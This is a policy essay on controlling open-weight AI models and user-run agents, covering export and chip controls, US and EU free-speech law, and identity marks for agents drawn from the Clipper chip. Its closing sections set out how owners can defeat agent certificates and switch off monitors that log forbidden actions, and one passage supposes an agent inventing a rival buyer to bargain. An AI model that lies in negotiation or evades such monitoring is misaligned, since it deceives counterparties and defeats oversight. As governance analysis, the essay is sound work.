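Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its model GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's order, under a licence that lets any company run it on its own hardware. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this and two other launches as responses to the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model in one day, so the order can at most have influenced the timing and the advertising. But the advertising had a basis in fact, since no US order could take GLM-5.2 away from someone who had saved a copy.

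Like Coin Center, Graylin and Rosenwasser think that such cut-offs drive foreign customers away from American models. They report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before June, so the order did not cause it. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models. Still, the figures show that customers who lose an American model can switch to a Chinese one.

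### Whether control of future releases could work

A government that can't recall a released model might still stop the next one from being released. The comparison with encryption gives less support on this point to the claim that software always spreads despite government controls.

Zimmermann could write PGP at home from mathematics that others had already published. If the government had stopped him in time, another competent programmer could have produced something similar. A leading AI model, however, needs a large company or a state behind it. Training a model at the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about nine and a half months, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $140 million, not including salaries or failed attempts.

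The size of a model's weights does little to stop people from copying them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That would fill more than 300 million printed pages, too many to scan as activists did with PGP. But the file fits on a portable drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download it in about 11 hours. Running the model is harder because it takes roughly 500 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than a normal home computer has. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only about 15 gigabytes for its weights, which a good home graphics card can hold. A control on large models would therefore affect well-equipped companies and criminals before it affected most home users.

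Few organisations can afford to publish strong models, and they often change their minds about doing so. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) classed 51% of the 96 models it was tracking as open in some form. Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed. It then promised to open Muse Spark but had not done so by early September. The Chinese developer Moonshot released K3 on stricter terms than K2. If commercial decisions can shrink the supply of open weights, a law could too. Khawam likewise thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

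Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against restricting model downloads by nationality, because developers would have to check every user's identity and people could get around the checks through intermediaries. It proposes that developers assess each model before release, with independent oversight, and restrict the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. Any model that passed would be open to everyone, which would avoid the problem Anthropic faced in June.

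When a developer gives a model's weights only to selected people, one dishonest or careless recipient can make them public. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to let researchers use the model on the developer's own computers, though they could then study it less freely. Thieves might also steal weights that the developer never meant to release.

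Other countries are a bigger obstacle, because an American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a file in China. In the 1990s American companies argued that export controls only handed customers to foreign competitors. Another Just Security article now argues similarly that if the United States shut down its own open-weight releases, developers around the world would build on Chinese models instead. The United States did have partners in controlling encryption. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to review mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but strong encryption remained easy to get. China is not a member, and its companies publish the most capable open-weight models.

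The United States can try to slow those companies by restricting the chips they train on, a method it never had against encryption. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the latest attempt to restrict their access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip exports now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

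Graylin and Rosenwasser consider chip controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. The narrowing is fair evidence that the controls did not stop Chinese developers, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows how quickly those developers would have advanced with all the chips they wanted.

An agreement with China would work better than pressure on it. China's security assessments and filings for public AI services already provide part of what an agreement would require. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Chinese officials could apply a similar check to published weights, but they would need a reason to do so because open models are winning Chinese companies customers abroad.

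Governments can therefore probably control future releases of the strongest models, but only with China's cooperation and only for a time. Training methods improve, so a model that costs $140 million this year will cost less later, and more organisations will be able to afford it. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. If every developer waited a year before publishing a model that was good at finding software flaws, companies could spend that year using closed models to find and repair them. A year would help much less against biological weapons, where Amodei expects a defence to take years.

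The home user would keep the agent they already have. It could still order kettles with today's weights, and better agent software might improve it. Over time it would fall behind hosted agents at harder tasks, especially if the developers of the best models stopped publishing them.

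## Whether publishing or running an agent is protected speech

Even where a government has the practical means to stop people from publishing or running agents, the law may forbid it from doing so. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Because the amendment binds only the government, a shop can demand a credential from the home user's agent without raising a constitutional question. But if the state orders every shop to turn away unregistered agents, as Hadfield proposes, a court can review that order.

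Since the 1990s, American judges have decided several cases about whether computer code counts as speech. The common summary, "code is speech", overstates what they decided.

### How courts test limits on speech

A prior restraint stops somebody from publishing until an official or a judge allows it. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, because an official who can withhold permission can silence critics, and people may censor themselves to keep that official friendly. Courts can still uphold a licensing scheme if it has safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time for the decision and prompt review by a court. It also required the censor to go to court and prove the case for suppression, though judges disagree about whether that requirement applies to every kind of licence.

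For other rules, courts ask how good the government's reasons are, and some tests are much stricter than others.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what a person says, or that dictate it | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules that limit speech for reasons unrelated to its content | A substantial interest, and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary |
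| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, and a rule that directly advances it and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Facts that a business must disclose about what it sells | Uncontroversial facts, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

Which test a court applies often decides the case. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure rules survive review under *Zauderer*, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. If an activity is not speech at all, none of these tests applies, and the government normally needs only a rational reason for its rule.

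### The encryption cases

Three people sued over the export controls on encryption. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether the controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book with printed source code, which is the text of a program as programmers write and read it. Officials decided that the controls didn't cover the book, but they classed a diskette holding the same code as a defence article. Judge Charles Richey upheld that decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was restricting the code to stop foreigners from using it to hide messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. When Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, Richey refused to second-guess the President's judgement on foreign policy, which made the test very easy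 for the government to pass. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules had changed, and never endorsed Richey's reasoning.

As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his paper, his source code or his instructions in English, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that the licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but that limit no longer applied if they referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

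Fletcher wrote that the ruling did not cover all software, because "much of it" is not expressive. The ruling also took no position on object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

Less than five months after the ruling, on 30 September 1999, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government relaxed the rules the following January, and the larger panel never ruled. The most famous opinion on code as speech therefore binds no court, although judges still borrow from it. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), law professor Alan Rozenshtein reads it as support for the modest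 claim that code can be speech, but that each piece of code needs its own examination.

The third case produced an appeals ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website to show students how computers work. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. A court considers what the code can do only when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would then have to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the export rules met that standard, because the government had just amended them, and the case went back to the trial court.

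Orin Kerr, another law professor, objected that Martin's reasoning would turn almost anything into speech. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr points out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the padlock. The objection undermines Martin's wording more than the result, since Junger was teaching a class. It applies more strongly to a person who hands over code so that somebody else can run it.

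### Rules aimed at what code does

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, under a law against distributing tools that break copy protection. He had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, which most people wanted for what it did. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order that Corley take the program down and stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which happen to have a slogan engraved on them. Because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, they applied intermediate scrutiny. Unlike a recipe, which a cook has to read and follow, a program can do its work after one click, and anyone can copy it around the world. Corley had not suggested a less restrictive way to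 prevent that.

The latest major ruling concerns files for making guns on a 3D printer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had already fought the federal government over such files and settled. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give the files to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company sued, but it lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use".

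The company lost because its complaint lacked specific facts about the code. The complaint grouped plain-text documents about firearms law with technical design files, and did not identify which files were ready to feed into a printer. The trial judge offered the company a chance to add facts about how expressive the code was, but it declined. The appeals court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) counts the ruling as helpful to technology companies because the judges accepted that some code qualifies as speech.

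Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or covers it only with further evidence that it is expressive. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree on this. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Supreme Court has told New Jersey to respond. A win for the company would help people who publish agent software show that their code is speech, but the code could still be restricted, as it was in *Corley*, where the court recognized the code as speech and upheld the order against it.

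The litigation over Tornado Cash comes closest to self-run agents, because it concerned software that kept running without its makers. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool people's cryptocurrency and pay it out again so that outsiders cannot match senders to recipients. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the sanctions law covers the property of foreigners and nobody owns or can alter the programs at issue. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court interpreted the word "property" and did not decide any question about speech, and Congress could change the statute.

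Prosecutors also charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, who argued that the case punished him for writing code. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss it, because the charges concerned what Storm and his partners had allegedly done with the code, including running a business around it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm then asked the judge to set the conviction aside.

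The appeals ruling gives the home user little help, since their agent has an obvious owner who can change it or turn it off. Storm's conviction is more of a worry for people who publish agent software and also run a service around it. The First Amendment protects the OpenClaw Foundation's daily operation of a registry of add-ons much less than it protects the foundation's code.

### Publishing agent software

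OpenClaw's source code has a better claim to protection than gun files do. Hundreds of contributors read it, criticise it and propose changes in public, the kind of use that persuaded Fletcher and Martin. A law from Congress requiring a certificate before anyone could post agent source code would be much like the rule Bernstein challenged, and it would be unworkable for a project whose core code can change hundreds of times a day. Requiring publishers to tell an agency where the code is, as the rules for some published encryption have done since 2000, would be far easier to defend.

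The skills that OpenClaw users share are a more unusual case because they are written in ordinary English. The government argued in 1999 that code loses protection because it can control a machine. Fletcher replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials unlimited power to license speech. In Fletcher's view, Bernstein's English instructions were even closer to the core of the First Amendment than his source code. The opinion has no legal force, but the point is a good one, and requiring a licence to publish skills would mean requiring people to get permission to publish prose.

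*Corley* leaves room for narrower bans. A law against distributing a tool built to forge credentials would target what the tool does, as the ban on DeCSS did. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because most of what people do with one is lawful. Banning the entire program would burden a great deal of legitimate publishing to prevent the unlawful uses.

### Publishing model weights

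Weights are a harder case for publishers, since even experts cannot read them. Rozenshtein compares a short Python program, which anyone with basic training can follow, with the weights of a small model, which are just a list of numbers. Real models have billions of these numbers. People publish weights so that other people's computers can run the model, which on this view makes weights much closer to object code than to source code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. It describes sharing weights as conduct, because people do not use weights to communicate.

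Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. They cite *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but Fletcher expressly left that question open. The analogy with object code is sensible, but it therefore has less legal support than they suggest.

The best argument on the other side is that people use models to write, translate and look things up, and a government can suppress expression by taking away the tools for it. This argument applies even if the weights are not speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though paper and ink are not speech themselves. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues along these lines that the First Amendment limits the government's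 power over the use of open models as well as their publication.

Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players never read its object code, and that users may have a similar right to a language model. But he argues that most users don't need the weights because they reach models through a company's servers. That argument was stronger in 2024, before the order on Fable showed how quickly users can lose a hosted model. Someone who wants to draft a pamphlet without any company reading it also has a use for the weights.

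The argument about tools would probably persuade a court to consider a free-speech challenge to limits on open-weight models, but it probably wouldn't do much to win the case. A separate article in Lawfare argues that judges would usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on dangerous models, and limits reviewed under that standard often survive. A safety test that blocked a few models for what they could do, and left people hundreds of others to write with, would have a good chance of being upheld. To defend a ban on all open weights, the government would have to show why a milder rule would not work.

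The government's reasons for banning a model would matter a great deal. If it banned Chinese open-weight models because they promote the Communist Party's values, the ban would conflict with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The government would have a much better chance if it based the ban on evidence that the models leak data or help attackers, since the Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in 2025 on the ground of data collection.

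### Running an agent

The home user who orders a kettle through an agent is shopping, and nobody has a constitutional right to shop without rules. A similar case is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the defendants sold a program that issued instructions to buy and sell currency futures, and told customers to follow them without second-guessing. A federal appeals court held that the government could require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because instructions that people follow mechanically did not serve the purposes of the First Amendment. When an agent places the trades itself, the customer doesn't even have to carry out the instructions.

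The decision concerned people who sold the program, and the court accepted that some buyers might treat its signals as ordinary advice, which could be speech. Still, the decision supports a registration rule for agents that trade, pay or sign contracts. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher likewise distinguished the export rules from building permits. A vindictive mayor could deny a newspaper a building permit, but such permits hardly ever give officials a chance to censor anyone.

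Preston Byrne, a lawyer quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, because the model only continues a text that the user's prompts brought about. On that view, controlling how ordinary people use such models is controlling expression. The argument is persuasive when a home user has a model summarise the news or help with a letter to a senator, but weak when an agent moves money, because the text it produces is then only a means of giving an order to a bank.

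Mowshowitz doubts that courts would go as far as Byrne wants and warns supporters against hoping that they do, because if judges forbade all control over how people use a model, the government would probably stop companies from training powerful models or keep the models away from the public. This is a fair warning about the likely result, though not an argument about what the Constitution means.

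A permit that covered every agent would therefore be easier to challenge than one limited to particular actions, because people would need a licence even to have software read and write in their own homes. The narrower permit would apply only when an agent opened an account or signed a contract, where governments already require people to register.

### What an agent writes

When the home user's agent writes to the seller of a second-hand bicycle, it is unclear whose speech the message is. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that it is nobody's, because an AI has no constitutional rights and its output does not communicate anything on behalf of its maker or its user. If he is right, the government could restrict agents' output for safety reasons without meeting the constitutional tests for restrictions on speech.

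Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people create with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech. They compare the model to a paintbrush but admit that a painter controls a brush much more closely than a user controls a model. Burning a flag is protected expression when done in protest, but not when someone drops the flag into a fire by accident. An agent's messages likewise look less like its user's speech the more freedom the agent has. If the home user tells the agent to ask whether the bicycle is still for sale, the message is effectively theirs. If they tell it to "get a good deal" and it invents a rival buyer, they did not intend that statement, and fraud isn't protected anyway.

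Readers have rights too, and *Lamont* protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda, regardless of its authors' rights. A court that accepted everything Salib says about speakers could still strike down a law that stopped people from reading what agents write about politics.

### Having to say "this is an AI"

Requiring an identity mark raises a separate problem, because the government would be making people say something. The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018, the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded abortions, because abortion was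 too controversial a subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how companies have since used the decision against more technical disclosures, including warnings about chemicals whose risks scientists dispute.

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI bears more closely on agents than the cases about elections and hate speech. xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, but he applied the tougher *Central Hudson* test and said that xAI might still win. The company has appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold infer from the recent cases that rules fare better when they require facts about how a product works than when they make a company judge its own product. A certification scheme would be fairly safe if it required a provider to state which model its agent uses, but not if it required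 the provider to publish an opinion on the agent's dangers to society.

A rule requiring agents that sell goods to say "This is an AI" would probably survive review under *Zauderer*, because the statement is short and factual, reveals nothing about the user, and prevents a likely misunderstanding. California has had a similar law since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

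The duty is harder to defend when nobody is selling anything. If the home user has an agent post their views on a school tax, a compulsory label might lead readers to dismiss an opinion a person really holds. The label may also be inaccurate if the person wrote the text and the agent only posted it. A court could apply strict scrutiny in such cases. Legislators could avoid most of these problems by limiting the duty to commerce and to cases where the recipient would otherwise be deceived.

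### Having to name the operator

A duty to name the operator restricts speech more, because it takes away anonymity. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It reasoned that people may have good reasons to hide their names, such as fear of retaliation, and that Ohio could punish fraud directly without making every author give a name.

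This objection applies to registration even when the message itself carries no name. The village of Stratton, also in Ohio, required people who went door to door promoting a cause to register at the mayor's office and carry a permit. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck the rule down as it applied to religious and political visitors. The registration forms were open to the public, a problem that a confidential register of agents could avoid. But the justices also objected to making citizens tell the government before they spoke to their neighbours, and confidentiality would not fix that. The pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose would therefore only partly address the objection.

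The Court added that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have been acceptable, because it would have fitted the village's aim of preventing fraud. The same distinction would suit agents. A home user whose agent sells bicycles or borrows money could hardly object to giving a name, since shopkeepers and borrowers already do, but could object strongly if the agent were writing to neighbours about a tax. The AI AGENT Act's register falls between these cases, because people use large platforms both to shop and to argue.

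When an agent is expressing its user's views, a duty to say "this is an AI" should therefore fare better in court than a duty to name the operator. When the agent is doing business, both duties would probably survive. The government could also more easily defend a rule that let investigators obtain the operator's name after showing a judge some evidence of wrongdoing. Many American courts already require such evidence before they unmask an anonymous writer online.

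### European law

All of this is American law. The European Union has no comparable line of cases on code as speech, and its courts do not sort rules into levels of scrutiny. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, private life, personal data and the freedom to conduct a business. Governments may limit these rights by law if the limit serves a recognised aim and is proportionate, meaning it goes no further than necessary. A European court could therefore accept a licensing requirement for publishing dangerous software more readily than an American court could, provided the government showed why the requirement was needed.

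A duty to disclose that an agent is an AI, like the one in Article 50 of the AI Act, is easy to justify because it involves no personal data. A register of operators is more open to legal challenge. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let anyone look up a company's ultimate owners. The court accepted the aim of fighting money laundering but found that giving the whole public access went too far. A public list of people who run agents at home would be at least as hard to defend. A list that only the authorities could search, and only for a stated reason, would be legally safer.

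Anonymous speech also has some protection in Europe. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, found that Austrian courts had violated a newspaper's freedom of expression. The courts had ordered it to identify people who posted political comments on its website, but had not first weighed the value of anonymity against the complaint. For commerce, EU law already requires more identification than most American proposals for agents would. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online marketplaces must collect a business seller's name, address and proof of identity before letting it trade. That rule already applies to an agent that sells for a business, but not to the home user's agent, which only buys.

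## Whether an identity mark can hold on software its user controls

A law that requires agents to carry an identity mark achieves little if the people running them can remove the mark or replace it with a false one. The US government faced the same problem in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which was supposed to add a mark for police use to every call it encrypted.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to replace its encryption with a chip designed by the NSA.

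The chip gave users strong protection against everyone except the government. Its keys were 80 bits long, so an eavesdropper would have had to search about 17 million times as many keys as under the 56-bit standard of the day. For each call, the two chips agreed on a new key, called the session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", which contained three items:

- the sending chip's serial number (32 bits)
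- a copy of the session key, encrypted with a "unit key" that belonged to that chip alone (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect errors (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

The government split a copy of each unit key between two escrow agents, NIST and a Treasury office. To split the key 1011, one agent might receive the random number 0110 and the other 1101. Someone with both numbers can recover the key by comparing them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

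Police with a wiretap order would record a call, decrypt the access field with the family key and read the serial number. They would ask both escrow agents for their parts of the unit key, combine them, and use the unit key to recover the session key and decrypt the call. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, points out that the unit key would also decrypt every later call on that telephone, including the other person's side.

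### A checksum anyone could satisfy

The access field helped the police only if users couldn't omit it or fill it with nonsense, so a chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it had received a field that passed a check. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the checksum and couldn't check whether the field contained the real session key.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how weak that test was. He experimented on a computer card from the NSA, later named Fortezza, which used the same access field for email and files. With a 16-bit checksum, an average of one random string in 65,536 passes, and the user's own card would test as many strings as the user liked. At 38 milliseconds a try, finding a string that passed took about 42 minutes on average. Other chips would accept this false field, but police who opened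 it would find random digits instead of a serial number and a session key.

Blaze had not given criminals a practical way to defeat wiretaps on Clipper phones, because few people would wait 42 minutes to make a call, though they might to send an email. An AT&T spokesman, quoted in a 1994 article in EFF's archive, added that users could get at the field on the card but not on the Clipper phone. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that private use was strictly voluntary.

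A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw. With 32 bits, the same search would have taken about five years on one card. But two users who both wanted to avoid the police could still have modified their software so that neither sent the access field. They could also have encrypted a message with another program before sending it through Clipper with a genuine access field, leaving the police with a second layer of encryption they could not open.

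According to Blaze, the problem arose because the field served the police, who took no part in the conversation and could do little to protect their interests once the chips were in use. Software on the user's computer controlled all communication with the card's chip, so one skilled programmer could write a modified version that other people could install without special skill.

Whether an identity mark can hold on an AI agent depends a great deal on whether the party relying on the mark cares if it is genuine. A bank that has to refund fraudulent payments has good reason to check a credential carefully. A shop that checks registrations only because the law requires it may accept anything that passes, since it wants to make the sale. A compulsory register would put many businesses in the shop's position.

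### Why people did not buy it

The government tried to create a market by buying the telephones itself. An internal memo released by the privacy group EPIC (1993) describes a plan to buy 9,000 at about $1,000 each. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in that product line, some without the Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). According to Blaze's notes to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years.

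The Fortezza card did better. The National Research Council reports that the NSA sought bids for 750,000 cards, mainly for a Defense Department messaging network that was expected to have up to 2 million users. The department could decide what equipment its own staff used, but nobody had that power over private telephone users. A company today can likewise require all its employees' agents to carry a mark.

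Clipper had technical problems besides the checksum. Its cipher was secret, so the only outside experts who could examine it were a small panel with security clearances. The cipher also ran only on special tamper-resistant chips, because anyone with a software version could have removed the access field.

That hardware also made Clipper hard to sell. By the 1990s a company could add encryption to its software at almost no cost per copy, while Clipper users had to buy a chip, and buyers had little reason to pay extra for a telephone that the government could tap. Froomkin explains that the government could not legally make the public use Clipper, so it hoped that bulk purchases would lower the price and that people would buy compatible equipment to communicate with federal agencies.

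The political objection was that Congress had never authorised the scheme. Officials could change the rules for releasing keys whenever they liked, and those rules gave people no rights if the escrow agents released a key improperly. Walker (1994), testifying to Congress, objected to the administration's approach but thought most Americans would accept compulsory escrow if a law established it and the courts held the keys. Walker's security company later designed a commercial escrow system.

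Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound access field, because the market would never have accepted the cost. Clipper's history is therefore weak evidence that a flawed mark makes a scheme fail, and better evidence that people won't pay for a mark that benefits only somebody else.

In 1995 the administration proposed a software version. Companies could export programs with keys of up to 64 bits, but only if the programs resisted alteration, did not encrypt until the user's key was in escrow, and would not communicate with altered copies. Froomkin notes that companies would also have had to keep their source code secret. No open-source program could have met these conditions. An agent certificate that required software its users could not change would exclude OpenClaw for the same reason.

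### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), by eleven cryptographers and security experts including Blaze, examined what any key recovery system would need, whoever held the keys. It concluded that such a system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption.

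Their argument about complexity started from a single police request. An escrow agent would have two hours, day or night, to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right key and send it securely. Requests could come from more than 17,000 police agencies in the United States alone. The system would have to work with hundreds of encryption products, an expected 100 million internet users and eventually hundreds of billions of session keys. Nobody had built a secure system of that size, and several smaller ones, including Clipper, had already shown flaws.

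Escrow agents would need highly trusted staff around the clock, and all users would pay for this, although most would gain nothing. A company might want a spare key to its stored files, but hardly anyone needs the key to a finished telephone call. A secure telephone can delete that key when the call ends, so nobody can decrypt a recording later. Escrow removes this protection, called forward secrecy, because it keeps a way to recover the key.

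Escrow also concentrated the risk. A thief who broke into an escrow agent might be able to read the messages of all its customers, rather than those of the one person whose computer was broken into. A dishonest employee of the agent could do the same. Because the police wanted access without users' knowledge, the people with the most reason to notice a misused key would never be told it had been used.

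In 2015 most of the same experts responded to new calls for access from the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) argued that the danger had grown because society depended more on encryption and because hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build in the access. As examples of concentrated risk, the report cited the recent theft of several federal agencies' records from the Office of Personnel Management and a break-in by Chinese agents to Google's database of surveillance targets. It also raised the problem of jurisdiction, since a British company whose messaging app had users in China might have to give Chinese police access too.

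The police had also overestimated what they would lose. An FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible. According to Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps officially counted for 2010, and they obtained the evidence in all six. He explains that they could often get the unencrypted text, or the keys, from a computer at one end of the conversation.

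### What a label or signature proves about an agent

Developers have proposed four main kinds of mark for agents or the text they produce.

| Mark | What it proves | Whom the relying party must trust | If the user edits the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared label | Nothing | The user | The user can keep, change or delete it |
| Signed request | The sender had access to a private key | Whoever linked the key to a person or company | The signature still works |
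| Remote attestation | Which software the device loaded | The hardware's manufacturer | The report shows the change |
| Watermark in text | The text probably came from a marked model | Whoever designed the watermark and runs the detector | The watermark may disappear |

A self-declared label can be as simple as a line in each web request that gives the agent's name. It helps a website treat honest visitors appropriately, but a home user can delete the line or copy one from another company's agent. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results, have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card doesn't prove that someone is running the model it describes.

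A signature is much harder to fake, but it shows only that the agent has access to the right private key, not which model or instructions it is using. If the home user replaces the model or rewrites the personality file, the signature still works. They could also copy the key to several computers and run different agents under one identity. Otsuka and colleagues find a similar limit in the systems companies use to issue short-lived certificates to running programs. These systems confirm that a trusted program is running, but they authenticate "the container and not the content".

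This limit hardly matters for assigning responsibility. A shop that wants to know who will pay for a wrong order needs a person's name, and a signature can lead to one no matter how often that person edits the agent. The limit becomes a problem when a certificate includes a claim about the software, such as that the agent passed a safety test, because the signature would remain valid after the claim became false.

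In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes a certificate that stops working when an agent's abilities change. In one example, a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing systems, its certificate stays valid. Zhou's certificate would include a hash of the agent's tools, a short number computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the number. Anyone relying on the certificate would compare it with a hash of the agent's current tools and refuse access if the two hashes differed. The hash leaves out memories and conversations, so the certificate would not expire whenever the agent learned something.

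Zhou, who works for a technology company, tested the design on chains of 5 to 20 agents. It detected all seven staged attacks without a false alarm and added less than 0.02% to the running time. But the design assumes that attackers control only agents, and that the people and organisations who authorise those agents are honest. A home user both authorises the agent and controls the software that reports its tools, so they could show the shop last month's list of tools while the agent runs with more.

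Monitoring the agent from outside has the same weakness. Kroehl, who runs the identity company MolTrust, describes software in the operating system that keeps a record of an agent's forbidden actions that the agent cannot suppress. This helps a person who doesn't trust their agent, but it does little for a shop that doesn't trust the person, because the owner of a computer can turn the monitor off.

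### Remote attestation

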